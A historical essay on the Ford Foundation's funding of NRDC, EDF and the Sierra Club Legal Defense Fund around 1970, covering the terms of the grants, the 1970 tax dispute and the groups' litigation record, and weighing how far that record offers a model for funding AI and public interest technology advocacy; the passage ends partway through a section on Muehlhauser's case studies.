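# The Ford Foundation's funding of NRDC and the Environmental Defense Fund as a model for AI advocacy

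## What did the Ford Foundation fund, and on what terms?

Around 1970 the Ford Foundation, then the largest private foundation in the United States, began funding small groups of lawyers who sued government agencies and companies to protect the environment. The best known are the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, now Earthjustice. Ford gave the three about $4.2 million between 1970 and 1977. In *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, the historian Paul Sabin (2015) credits Ford-funded law groups with delaying the Alaskan oil pipeline for more than three years and helping to remove the pesticide DDT from the American market.

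People who fund work on the risks of artificial intelligence face a problem similar to Ford's. The harms they worry about would fall on nearly everyone, the companies concerned can afford as many lawyers as they like, and the advocacy groups on the other side are mostly young and depend on grants. Ford's environmental programme seems to have built lasting institutions with modest early funding, and a 2018 memo for Ford itself used public interest law as a precedent. But Ford did not start all of these groups, it attached demanding conditions to its money, and the tax authorities came close to ending the programme in its first year.

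A public-interest law firm is a nonprofit that litigates for broad interests, such as clean air, that would otherwise go unrepresented. Halpern (1976), in *Public Interest Law*, describes interests "so diffuse that they are outside the normal marketplace" for legal services. A utility that wants to dam a river can make enough money from it to justify hiring lawyers, while the people who would rather keep the river each lose too little to pay for a lawsuit. So a donor pays the lawyers' salaries, and the lawyers represent citizen groups for free. Because there are so few of these lawyers, they look for cases that will set a precedent. Charles Halpern had co-founded one such firm, the Center for Law and Social Policy (CLASP) in Washington. He writes that many lawyers in the field came from government or corporate practice and had seen agencies settle important questions after hearing only from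 the industries they regulated.

Nonprofit groups were already bringing test cases in 1970, but applying the idea to rivers and pesticides was new. The American Civil Liberties Union brought cases on free speech and other liberties. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which started in 1940 under Thurgood Marshall, had argued for the plaintiffs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court case against segregated schooling. According to the Ford Foundation's own history of its law programmes, it gave the Legal Defense Fund small project grants for fifteen years, then long-term core support from 1967. It then gave start-up money to Mexican-American, Native American and Puerto Rican groups on the same pattern. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, puts Ford's spending on civil rights litigation groups at $18 million between 1967 and 1975. The environmental grants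 were a smaller branch of that programme.

### How NRDC came to exist

NRDC grew out of two groups that had not planned to work together. One was a circle of New York lawyers who had fought Consolidated Edison's plan to build a power station at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. In 1965 a federal appeals court ruled that citizens could sue to protect a place's scenic and recreational value, which gave lawyers reason to think more such suits might succeed. According to *Natural Resources Defense Council Is Founded* (Yearley, 2023), the circle included David Sive, who had worked on the Storm King case, and two Republican Wall Street lawyers, Stephen Duggan and Whitney North Seymour Jr. They hired John Adams, a former assistant US attorney, as their first staff member.

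The other group came from Yale Law School. In November 1968 a student, Gus Speth, drafted a proposal titled "The Environmental Legal Defense Fund", plainly with the NAACP's lawyers in mind. In a report that Sabin found in NRDC's papers, Speth told the other students about a telephone call with Frank Barry, one of the people weighing the plan. Barry had not cared much for the specifics, but he said of the students' CVs, "Our eyes popped out." By 1969 the students were asking Ford for money.

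Ford brought the two groups together and made its grant conditional on their merging. Accounts differ on how hard it pushed. SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council* (2016), an archival history, says NRDC merged with the students "at the recommendation" of Ford; Yearley calls the merger a requirement; and Sabin, who worked in the files of both organisations, calls it forced. Sabin's account is the most reliable, and even a recommendation from the only large funder available would have been hard to decline. The merger gave Ford both the students, who had the plan and were ready to work on it full time, and the Wall Street lawyers, whose names would reassure trustees and congressmen.

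NRDC incorporated in New York in February 1970. At first it ran like an ordinary law firm, with senior attorneys as partners, and by 1972 it also had offices in Washington and Palo Alto. In its 2010 annual report, NRDC credits Adams and the Yale students with the founding. They did the work, but without Ford there would probably have been two smaller organisations, or one, or none.

### What Ford paid, and to whom

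EDF, by contrast, had existed since 1967, and by 1970 it had won a ruling in a federal appeals court over DDT. Ford had paid for suits against DDT before then, but through an early grant of $100,000 to the National Audubon Society's Rachel Carson Fund. Ford's direct grants to EDF date from 1971, so they enlarged an existing organization, and Philanthropy Roundtable is wrong to write that Ford "helped launch" it. The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund falls between NRDC and EDF. It was new when Ford's money arrived in 1971, but it was the legal arm of a membership club that dated from 1892 and had already gone to court itself.

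| Group | Ford grants | Period | Position when Ford's money came |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRDC, launch grant | $410,000 | 1970 | New; Ford arranged the merger |
| NRDC, total including launch | $2.6 million | 1970–1977 | |
| EDF | $994,000 | 1971–1977 | Four years old, with a court victory |
| Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund | $603,000 | 1971–1977 | New arm of an old club |

These figures come from Philanthropy Roundtable, which is critical of Ford's politics and lists as a source Robert Mitchell's 1985 study for the research institute Resources for the Future. They are secondary figures and may be off at the margins. The broad picture has better support. Sabin, from the foundation's own archive, describes the leading environmental law firms as predominantly Ford-funded, and the Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin, summarising work by Joel Handler and colleagues,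 likewise attributes the spread of charity-supported firms in the early 1970s largely to Ford. (Handler was not a complete outsider, having written a monitoring report on CLASP for Ford in 1977.)

Philanthropy Roundtable cites a larger figure that needs more caution. In a 1975 survey, 86 public-interest law groups reported receiving $61 million from donors over five years, more than half of it (over $30 million) from Ford. The three environmental groups account for $4.2 million and the civil rights groups for $18 million, both over longer periods, so either Ford gave a good deal of money to the remaining groups or the survey's count was generous. The survey also put the number of salaried attorneys at 589, while Halpern mentions a few dozen public interest lawyers at most, so the two counts evidently cover different things.

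The NRDC launch grant of $410,000 is worth about $3.5 million in 2026 money, based on a rise in the US consumer price index from an average of 38.8 in 1970 to roughly 330 in 2026, or about 8.5-fold. The seven-year total of $2.6 million is harder to convert, because high inflation meant a dollar bought much less in 1977 than in 1970. It is worth between about $14 million, if all the money had arrived in 1977, and about $22 million, if it had all arrived in 1970.

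### Reform through the courts, under the eye of Congress

Three men at Ford shaped the programme. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, became the foundation's president in 1966 and held that law "must be an active, not a passive force". Gordon Harrison ran the work on resources and the environment, and Sanford Jaffe handled the public interest law firms. Ford wanted somebody to fight the highway departments and the dam builders in court. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, quotes a phrase from Sabin's article that describes the aim as an "antagonist of government" that would stay within the American legal system.

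Ford preferred well-credentialed lawyers for that reason. Judges would listen to them, and so would the people who could hurt Ford, of whom there were many by then. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, and Ford's 1968 support for community-run school boards in New York ended in a bitter public row. In February 1969, members of Congress questioned Bundy at hearings on tax reform, on subjects including travel grants to former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy.

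Ford was about to pay people to sue the federal government while the government was deciding how much freedom foundations should have. In April 1969, ten months before NRDC incorporated, Wilbur Mills, chairman of the tax-writing committee of the House of Representatives, wrote to Bundy about "allegations" that Ford meant to fund a "novel approach" to environmental law. Mills wrote again in May. On December 23 Seymour and Duggan met Ford's staff, and their notes record the foundation's worry about the "attitude of Congress and other Feds". A week later President Nixon signed a law that taxed foundations' investment income and penalized grants for lobbying.

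### The safeguards

Ford responded by trying to make the law firms hard to attack, starting before it gave them any money. Applicants needed a board of establishment lawyers. CLASP, which Halpern and three colleagues were running from a row house, waited more than a year for its grant. In that time it recruited trustees with the help of former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg, lived on start-up money from smaller foundations, and won an early round in the Alaska pipeline case. Ford also tried, unsuccessfully, to merge CLASP into the National Legal Aid and Defender Association, an older and safer body. Halpern later remembered Ford in 1970 as "very gun shy".

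Ford's conditions extended to individuals. Bruce Terris, one of CLASP's founders, also chaired the Democratic Party's central committee in Washington, and Ford pressed him to give up one of the two posts. CLASP replied that he kept law and politics strictly separate. Terris left for private practice in 1970, before Ford's first grant came through. At EDF, Ford's staff thought Victor Yannacone, the lawyer who toured Earth Day rallies telling students to "sue the bastards", could not be "advised, guided or controlled". Yannacone left EDF in 1969 and complained that he had been sacrificed to please Ford, though Sabin notes that he and EDF had many other disagreements. The Terris case is clearer evidence of pressure because Ford's demand is on record and concerned party politics, which the tax rules made a real danger to a charity.

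Above the individual firms Ford set an advisory committee of four eminent lawyers: William Gossett, Bernard Segal, Orison Marden and Whitney North Seymour Sr., all of them past presidents of the American Bar Association. Bundy regularly came to its meetings. Harrison was candid about the committee's use, which was to "tranquilize the doubters" among trustees and regulators. It had real work to do as well. Each firm had an internal litigation committee, and Ford's advisers passed judgment on those committees and on the boards. That is one step removed from approving lawsuits, and the distance protected both sides: the firm could tell a court that its cases were its own, and Ford could tell Congress that responsible people had looked them over. (Seymour Sr. was also the father of one of NRDC's founders, so the distance was not always great.)

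After making the grants, Ford took advice from an outside law firm, commissioned monitoring reports, and as late as February 1977 warned the firms it funded that trustees who lived out of town were not doing enough. According to Sabin, though, Ford had the most influence when the groups were founded. By the time a monitor arrived, Ford had already influenced who sat on the board and which founders stayed.

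### The tax dispute of 1970

The funding depended on tax exemption, the charitable status that frees a group from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Ford's advisers disagreed about whether the law firms would qualify. Lewis Powell, whom Nixon would soon appoint to the Supreme Court, told the foundation they would not. Jaffe recalled that the staff then found a retired justice who thought they would.

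In the autumn of 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took Powell's side. It refused NRDC a tax exemption for its legal work and threatened the exemptions of every foundation-supported public interest law firm. It had reason to question whether such work was charitable. Suing for the poor, or for victims of discrimination, counted as charity because of who the clients were, but nobody had settled whether suing for cleaner air, which benefits rich and poor alike, was charity too. IRS staff also asked whether the firms might serve their donors' private interests or disrupt the courts.

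The groups and their supporters campaigned hard against the ruling. In mid-October Senator Clifford Case and Bernard Wolfman, dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, wrote to the Treasury Secretary. Boris Bittker, a tax scholar at Yale, followed some days later. Wolfman and Bittker both argued that, at a time of campus unrest, the government was about to punish students for wanting to work within the system. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader and no relation to the foundation, sent Nixon a telegram asking him to have the ruling reversed. Two of Nixon's own environmental appointees, William Ruckelshaus and Russell Train, also spoke up for the firms. *The New York Times* reported on November 9 that the uncertainty was holding up the foundation's grant. Within days the IRS gave way and granted NRDC its exemption. The dispute had lasted about six weeks.

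It is unclear whether the White House had directed the IRS to pursue the firms. The White House wanted the agency to go after "left-wing organizations" that depended on foundation money, but Sabin found no document naming NRDC or the other law firms as targets.

Ford's caution seems to have helped save the programme, since Wolfman and Bittker could hardly have written as they did about a group under Yannacone. But protecting the environment was also very popular in 1970, with both Republicans and Democrats, and a less respectable NRDC might have found defenders too. A later case suggests that having defenders mattered. The Center on Corporate Responsibility, which grew out of a campaign against General Motors, applied for a tax exemption and the IRS did not act. Halpern writes that the Center was "moribund" by the time a court ordered the agency to grant one.

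Even after this victory, tax-exempt groups faced tight restrictions on lobbying, so the environmental lawyers could do little when the oil companies took the Alaska pipeline from the courts to Congress. The IRS also did not yet let exempt firms accept the fees that some courts awarded them.

### Two who stayed away

Some people in the same field thought Ford's conditions too strict. Marian Wright Edelman ran the Washington Research Project, a law group concerned with federal programmes for the poor that later became the Children's Defense Fund. In 1970 Edelman told the *Yale Law Journal* that the respectable boards foundations demanded were "a front", and said "I wouldn't go to Ford for money, because I don't want their conditions." Edelman preferred to rely on many small foundations, so that none could cripple the group by leaving. Edelman had experience of dealing with Ford, having tried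 a year earlier to help CLASP through its negotiations with the foundation.

When consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen opened a litigation group in 1972, it took no foundation money and relied on publication sales and individual gifts. Nader could use his fame to raise money, which most young lawyers could not. Other lawyers set up ordinary partnerships and charged citizen groups modest fees, because they doubted that foundations would keep funding the work. Halpern remembers that those clients were slow to come and to pay.

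Ford had reasons for its conditions, and Edelman did not really rebut them. Congress had just disciplined the foundation, so it could not fund litigators without supervising them, and every grantee might have lost its tax exemption over one scandal. But Edelman saw that the conditions favoured people who already had access to men like Goldberg and gave one funder a say in who could lead.

### Ford's exit

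Ford did not intend to fund the firms permanently. Many of them had begun openly as experiments, Halpern writes, "without any expectation of permanence", and by the mid-1970s the foundations were about to reassess their commitments. Some lawyers had already returned to conventional practice. In 1976 Ford and the American Bar Association published a report in which Jaffe (1976) described the foundation's dealings with 16 firms.

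The end of Ford's funding for the environmental groups is harder to date than its start. The published totals stop at 1977, when Ford was still supervising its grantees. Bundy left in 1979, and the next president, Franklin Thomas, turned the foundation back towards the most severely disadvantaged Americans, a focus that did not clearly cover environmental law. Ford most likely withdrew gradually over the late 1970s. It continued to support public interest lawsuits more generally through the 1980s and 1990s, according to Hershkoff and Hollander's *Rights into Action*.

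Halpern had expected that citizen groups could support themselves only in rare cases. The large environmental groups were exceptions because they could recruit members. EDF had been building a membership from early on. NRDC began as a law firm with no members, but it had 18,000 by 1974, while Ford was still funding it. By the early 2000s it had about a million members and an annual budget of around $55 million. In 2014 it raised $129 million, about fifty times what Ford gave it between 1970 and 1977, or roughly ten times after adjusting for inflation.

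## What did the groups achieve, and how much was due to Ford?

The lawyers Ford funded delayed many highways, airports and power plants in the 1970s, though most of those delays are now forgotten. The pipeline delay and the end of DDT are better known, and *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* groups them with the defeat of a Disney resort in California's Sierra Nevada. In all three cases, the lawyers went to court before Ford gave them a direct grant.

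In 1970 EDF won a court ruling on DDT that required the Department of Agriculture, which then regulated pesticides, to act on EDF's request or explain why it would not. In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), banned almost all uses of DDT. The lawsuits had made it hard for officials to ignore the issue, but the decision to ban was the EPA's.

The Sierra Club sued in 1969 to stop the Forest Service from approving a Disney ski resort in the Mineral King valley. The club lost in the Supreme Court in 1972. The Court ruled in *Sierra Club v. Morton* that a long-standing interest in wild places did not give the club standing, the right to bring a case. It had to show that its own members used the valley. The club rewrote its complaint to say that they did, the project stalled, and in 1978 Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park.

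### The Alaska pipeline, from filing to result

In 1968 oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast. The following June they applied to run a pipeline 800 miles south to the port of Valdez, mostly across federal land, and asked for permits by July. The founder of Friends of the Earth called James Moorman, a lawyer at CLASP, and asked if he could stop the pipeline. Moorman looked for a law to use and found very little. Then, according to Eye on the Arctic's *What environmentalists won by losing the Trans-Alaska Pipeline battle* (2017), he noticed a phrase in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The act required federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" of a major project's environmental effects before approving it. Nobody knew how detailed the statement had to be, or whether a court would enforce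 the requirement.

The Interior Department's statement on the first stage of construction, a supply road, was seven pages long. On March 26, 1970, CLASP sued on behalf of the Wilderness Society, Friends of the Earth and EDF, and attached affidavits from biologists, seismologists and pipeline engineers. Four weeks later a federal judge, George Hart, halted the work because the department had not complied with NEPA and because the companies wanted a strip of land at least 100 feet wide, when the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 allowed 25 feet on either side of the pipe. The opinion in *Wilderness Society v. Hickel* (Hart 1970) lists only three lawyers for the plaintiffs.

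After that the case became a dispute over paperwork. The Wilderness Society's *Alyeska Pipeline Service v. Wilderness Society Brief for the Respondents* (1974) gives the dates. Interior published a draft statement in January 1971, after letting Alyeska, the companies' consortium, soften it. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned this by demanding documents. The plaintiffs' experts attacked the draft at public hearings, and so did other agencies. Ruckelshaus wrote that the applicant had not yet worked out the final design. Interior started again with a new team and released nine volumes in March 1972. The plaintiffs sent these to experts across the country and returned four volumes of comments in 45 days. Lawyers from EDF and NRDC joined in as the work grew.

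Hart accepted the nine volumes in August 1972. In February 1973 the appeals court reversed him, but only on the width of the strip, and left the NEPA questions undecided. NEPA was therefore only partly responsible for stopping the pipeline. It helped win the first injunction and forced the redesign, but the appeals court based its decision on an old land rule that, as Environmental Law Reporter (1973) noted, commentators had tended to overlook.

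Only Congress could widen the strip, so the companies turned to lawmakers. On July 17, 1973, the Senate split 49–49 on an amendment by Mike Gravel of Alaska to end the NEPA litigation, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. The House agreed by 221 to 198. The Arab oil embargo that October ended the remaining opposition, and Nixon signed the bill in November. The act barred further NEPA suits over the pipeline and imposed new technical and environmental safeguards.

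The companies got their pipeline more than three years late and in a different form. The engineers raised some sections, insulated others and put some on sliders so that the pipe could move in an earthquake, rather than burying hot pipe in frozen ground. The Wilderness Society had a motive to talk up these benefits, since it was asking the Supreme Court to make Alyeska pay part of its legal costs. (The Court refused in 1975, which left such cases dependent on donors.) But its brief quotes Gravel himself telling a Senate committee that the delay had "served a very useful purpose" and that the line would be safer for it. The government's own engineers might have insisted on changes anyway, since a federal task force had warned in September 1969 that the companies' plans were not ready. But Interior then went ahead with the road, so the warning would probably not have been enough.

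### The case for Ford's importance

A proposal from CLASP in Ford's archive is dated April 24, 1970, the day after Hart's injunction, so Ford's money did not pay for that victory. It could pay for the next three years of depositions, expert comments and appeals against a consortium of seven oil companies, and most of the delay came in those years.

Sabin found that Ford was the law firms' main funder. The political scientist Christopher Bosso makes a broader finding in *Environment, Inc.* (2005): foundations supplied "critical seed capital to virtually every organization" that environmentalists created in the 1960s and early 1970s, and several groups relied heavily on them until they had to find other income. Public interest law as a whole also relied on foundations, which provided over 40% of the field's income in 1975, as Cummings reports in *The Future of Public Interest Law* (2011).

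NRDC is the best evidence of Ford's impact because Ford arranged the merger that created it, so NRDC's own cases are easier to credit to the foundation than the pipeline is. *The Long Environmental Justice Movement* (Purdy, 2018) gives an example from 1976, when NRDC forced the EPA to develop water-quality criteria and discharge standards for 65 toxic chemicals and families of chemicals. Congress had already passed a clean water law, but somebody had to make the agency carry it out.

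NRDC, EDF and Earthjustice are all still litigating more than fifty years later, and NRDC long ago outgrew its Ford grants. Their survival is impressive but weaker evidence than it looks, because Ford dealt with 16 public interest law firms, and people who hold up its programme as a model usually pick the two or three that became famous.

### The case for the wave

Concern about pollution was rising fast before NRDC opened. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a national problem that should get more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study of how philanthropy builds fields, cites both this rise and the first Earth Day in April 1970. Histories put Earth Day attendance at 20 million, across about 12,000 locally organised events. Muehlhauser is suspicious of the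 attendance figure but notes that a third of it would still be enormous, and he thinks major donors helped with a negligible share of the events.

Politicians could see all this. Only one member of Congress voted against the Clean Air Act of 1970, and Purdy gives the average vote on the decade's major environmental statutes as 76 to 5 in the Senate and 331 to 30 in the House. Majorities that large can be explained without a foundation's influence.

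The older membership groups grew as well, without having been Ford's creations:

| Group | Members in 1960 | Members in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 16,500 | 246,000 |
| National Audubon Society | 32,000 | 400,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 10,000 | 52,000 |

These figures, which Muehlhauser takes from Bosso, matter because dues and small gifts later paid for much of the movement. Other kinds of public interest law had fewer such donors. Cummings cites one survey in which foundations' share of income had fallen to 21% by 2004, but it included legal aid offices, which rely on government money. In another survey, which covered only prominent groups, foundations still supplied 37% of income and individuals 28%.

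The groups that made their names with NEPA had little to do with creating it. Senator Henry Jackson, a long-time conservationist, came up with the bill in 1968. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the major environmental organisations played essentially no part in writing or passing it and did not think it very important even afterwards. The language on impact statements was vague and nearly dropped out of the final version, but the first judges to interpret it happened to read it broadly. Lawyers outside the Ford-funded groups also brought cases before those judges. Anthony Roisman, who worked in a private partnership, won the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling for a local Maryland committee, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. That ruling did more than any other early decision to give NEPA force.

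### Telling the two apart

Comparing the groups Ford funded with similar ones it considered but did not fund would help show how much of their success was due to Ford. Ford planned to support Environmental Action, which the organisers of Earth Day set up, but dropped the plan at a late stage. Environmental Action is a poor match for NRDC because it organised and campaigned rather than suing. Law firms that Ford turned down would be a better comparison, if Ford's archive holds enough of their proposals.

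One could also check the court dockets to see whether another plaintiff had lawyers ready to bring each important suit. The answer is plainly yes for Calvert Cliffs but seems to be no for the pipeline, since the Wilderness Society's brief says the three plaintiffs could not have afforded the case themselves. A third test would compare impact statements from the early 1970s. If Ford's grants made the difference, federal offices within reach of Ford-funded lawyers should have written better ones than offices elsewhere.

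Without such work, any estimate is partly a guess. Ford probably had almost no effect on whether the early statutes passed, but it probably did a good deal to make enforcement faster and more vigorous in the years before membership income arrived. EDF already had a court victory and was recruiting members, so it would most likely have survived without Ford, though at a smaller size. It is less clear that NRDC would have survived.

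### Courts, elites and distrust

Some critics doubt that the lawsuits were worth much. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts rarely produce large social changes on their own, because judges have no budget or police and seldom stray far from what elected politicians will accept. He also argued that reformers who rely on courts may neglect politics. The pipeline case fits this argument quite well, since the plaintiffs won in the appeals court and Congress undid their victory within the year. But the delay still had value, as Gravel admitted. Environmental lawyers were also mostly asking judges to enforce laws that Congress had just passed by huge margins, which on Rosenberg's own account is when courts are most likely to be effective.

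The charge of elitism stems from the people Ford chose to fund. Purdy argues that Ford's grants consistently favoured expert advocacy over grassroots organising, and that this shaped which problems counted as environmental. In 1976 Jaffe, who ran Ford's programme, asked whether the firms' choice of clients left out important interests. He answered, apparently as reassurance, that the firms mostly represented "established and well-informed groups". Six years later, residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black part of North Carolina, lay in front of trucks to try to block a dump for contaminated soil. Police arrested more than 500 people. The protest arose outside the established environmental groups. In 1990 activists complained about how few non-white staff those groups had, and EDF's director, Fred Krupp, agreed that they had done "a miserable job of reaching out to minorities".

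Purdy does not think the eminent lawyers on the boards restrained the young ones, and cites the toxic chemicals case, among others, as evidence. He also gives an innocent explanation for part of the neglect. The people who built environmental law were working at the end of a long period of falling inequality, and they expected other policies to look after the poor. The evidence that Ford preferred to fund lawyers is clearer than the evidence that those lawyers drew effort away from local organising. Ford had just been through a fight with Congress over political grants, and if it had not paid for lawyers, it might well have paid for more research rather than organising.

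Sabin himself makes a less familiar criticism, that the lawyers helped wear down the faith in government that had lasted since Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Year after year they told judges and the public that federal agencies were careless or served industry. They wanted better agencies, but their attacks added to those of conservatives who wanted to shrink the same agencies. According to Jotwell's summary of the argument, suits against projects like the pipeline also split the Democratic coalition, because those projects gave jobs to its working-class voters.

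*Beyond "Big Government"*, a review of Sabin's later book *Public Citizens* (2021), replies that the public interest lawyers nearly always asked for more regulation and often got it, and that sharing a complaint with Ronald Reagan did not make them his allies. When they tried to limit agencies' discretion, they often lost. The review cites two Supreme Court cases to which NRDC was a party, *Vermont Yankee* in 1978 and *Chevron* in 1984, that gave agencies more discretion. The legal historian McEvoy takes a position between the two, calling environmental law both "the crowning achievement and the Achilles' heel" of the New Deal's legal system.

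Sabin's claim about public trust is hard to test, because Vietnam and Watergate damaged trust in the same years and the lawyers' suspicion of agencies may have been a symptom of the decline as much as a cause. The review itself makes a more concrete criticism, that NEPA gave anyone with money and a lawyer a way to slow down public projects, including ones environmentalists like. In 2021 New York's transport authority said the environmental review of a toll for driving into Manhattan, meant to cut traffic and fund public transport, would take about sixteen months.

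### The conservative law firms

Conservative donors and businesses responded to the liberal legal groups by funding their own public interest law firms. Steven Teles describes this in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser summarises at length. The first of these firms did badly. Their founders organised them by region, which tied them to local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles whenever a government programme was good for profits. The firms also spent their time reacting to liberal lawsuits and had little agenda of their own.

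In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that harshly criticised nearly all of this. He told donors to organise by issue, move most of the work to Washington, depend less on business, and compete for law students, who then saw public-spirited law as something liberals did. He thought friend-of-the-court briefs were easy to count and achieved little. Several foundations took the advice, and by the 1990s they had moved their money. The Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991) later won Supreme Court cases, which the older firms had seldom done. The Federalist Society, which conservative students started in the early 1980s, built a network of lawyers from which later administrations could choose judges.

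Teles describes this as a reaction to liberal law schools, legal aid offices and rights groups as well as the environmental firms, so it can't be attributed to Ford's environmental grants alone. He advises later imitators not to make "carbon copies" of the conservatives' organisations, because the successful ones addressed particular weaknesses in their own movement. The Federalist Society, for example, made sense for students who felt isolated in liberal law schools. He credits the conservative donors with making many different bets, staying close to the people they funded, and being honest about failure.

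### A less friendly bench

The conservative movement also changed the courts where the environmental groups argued their cases. Cummings notes that Republicans held the presidency for seven of the ten terms before 2008 and that the judges they appointed made liberal lawyers warier of federal court. Some of the damage was procedural, such as the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Buckhannon*, which stopped plaintiffs from recovering legal fees when a lawsuit pushed the other side into changing its conduct without a court order.

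In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that NEPA did not require the agency approving a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining it might encourage, since those were separate projects. The Court also told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies on how much an impact statement should cover. In *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, Lazarus (2025) writes that for some fifty years courts and legislatures mostly adjusted older areas of law to make room for environmental protection. He argues that the Court's recent decisions raise the possibility of "a broader theoretical unraveling" that extends beyond NEPA.

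A seven-page statement like the one in the pipeline case would presumably still fail today. But in 1972 the plaintiffs' main objection to Interior's nine volumes was that they left out a separate gas pipeline, which the department expected somebody to build across Canada. That argument would very probably lose after *Seven County*.

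## Who has used the case as a model for technology and AI funding?

Hardly anyone writing about AI has proposed copying NRDC or EDF. Ford has cited public interest law in general as a precedent for its technology work, and a few people have studied the history of environmentalism for advice on AI safety, but they rarely mention the environmental law groups. The closest to a direct use is a footnote in Muehlhauser's 2017 study of early field growth, which quotes Teles on the groups Ford funded, including NRDC, EDF and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund. But the footnote belongs to his case study of conservative lawyers, where it describes part of the opposition they faced. He doesn't mention the three groups when he discusses environmentalism.

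### Public interest law as a precedent

The fullest comparison is Freedman Consulting's *Here to There*, the 2018 memo for Ford. Ford wanted to build a field it called public interest technology, meaning the work of technologists in government, advocacy and civil society, and the consultants considered how far public interest law could serve as a guide. In 2016 they had written *A Pivotal Moment*, a report for Ford on how to develop a new generation of such technologists. They met many technologists who were excited by the idea, though a common worry was how to move between private and public interest jobs.

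Their history of the field starts with legal aid societies for immigrants and defence funds like the NAACP's, then turns to Ford. Ford founded civil rights law groups and paid for law school clinics, and two law professors later called it the "catalyst" for the clinics. Its pilot legal aid offices became a model for the federal Legal Services Program, part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. In the late 1980s it helped the American Bar Association start a project that made pro bono work normal at large firms.

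The environmental groups are missing from this history, and so are the tax dispute of 1970 and Ford's vetting of boards and founders.

Freedman Consulting found six parallels between the two fields. Public interest was already rising when Ford invested in law, and curiosity about technology was rising in the 2010s. The market supplied too little of the work, nobody was sure who would pay for it in the long run, and society needed specialists in many subjects. Both professions lacked diversity, and young people in both wanted meaningful jobs. The differences are more interesting:

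| | Law | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of government | Comes with the job | Many technologists never deal with it |
| Government's knowledge of the profession | Good | Often poor |
| Credentials | A required degree | No agreed test or definition |
| Daily work | Tied to questions of justice | Technologists can ignore such questions |
| Changing sectors | A whole industry helps lawyers move | Little help |
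| Training | Law school | Many routes, some informal |
| Independent public interest groups | Common | Very few, such as Code for America |

The last row rests on a mistake. The consultants put the number of public interest law centres at about 92 when Ford's studies came out in the 1970s, and at more than 1,000 by 2000. A few pages later they write that nearly 100 such groups existed before Ford's investment, citing the same page of the same 1977 article. The first statement is almost certainly right. The 1975 survey counted 86 groups, which had received more than half their donations from Ford. So law may also have had few independent groups until a foundation funded them, which makes the shortage of such groups in technology a weaker reason to doubt that the model would transfer.

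The parallel about markets has a bigger problem. Halpern argued that people who each have a small stake in a river cannot hire a lawyer to defend it, whereas the memo is about a shortage of technologists in public interest jobs. More engineers in city governments would help with that shortage but would not give anyone an advocate against a company. Ford's technology programme took up the part of its legal programme that trained and placed people, but left out the "antagonist of government" role that Ford had wanted the environmental firms to play.

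The memo ends with five lessons:

- Plan carefully, as Ford did when it paid for three publications on the purpose, form and finances of public interest law.
- Draw money from several sources, including government and private firms.
- Reach students early, through fellowships, clinics, internships and help with loans.
- Bring in corporate allies, as the American Bar Association did with the large law firms.
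- Share knowledge with other countries.

The advice on funding and education fits the history well. The case for planning is weaker, because one of the three publications, a book on the economics of the field, came out in 1978, eight years after NRDC's launch grant. The plan that led to NRDC was a student's proposal. As for corporate allies, a technology company can lend engineers to a city or a food bank without much conflict, but there would be more conflict if it helped a group that wants to regulate or sue it. The first conservative law firms depended on local businessmen, which made them less effective.

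### What became of public interest technology

Darren Walker, then Ford's president, brought funders and technologists together in 2018. The programme that followed included a fellowship with Mozilla and a network of universities that train public interest technologists. By 2021, people from the field were discussing it at the White House.

Bridgespan's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the results in an interview with two leaders of the Siegel Family Endowment, which funded the field alongside Ford. Katy Knight, its president, says the community is now too large to fit in one room. Joshua Elder, who heads its grantmaking, counts the coalition of universities, researchers and funders as one of the biggest successes. Both are assessing their own investment, so the problems they admit are more informative than their praise. Universities worked together at first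 because grants paid for joint projects and student challenges. "That worked," Elder says. "But it wasn't sustainable." Knight adds that funders gradually withdrew from open-source software, though much of the internet still depends on its unpaid or poorly paid maintainers.

NRDC could turn to its members for money when Ford's funding ended. A university network has no obvious equivalent source, since few people will donate $20 a year to support cooperation between computer science departments.

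Knight also rejects the idea of a separate field called public interest AI. She argues that AI is a technology and that the field of public interest technology already exists.

Others have taken up the litigation strategy but not the foundation's funding programme. In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed Australian litigators, activists and scholars about using the courts to hold AI and automated decision-making to account. They argue that new regulation faces political obstacles, so governance will have to rely at least partly on enforcing existing law. They discuss public interest litigation in general, but NRDC's 1976 case on toxic chemicals relied on the same reasoning.

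### The environmental movement as advice

Muehlhauser's study is the most closely connected to AI grants. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on AI risk. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. AI was also the area where Open Philanthropy was most likely to apply the lessons soon.

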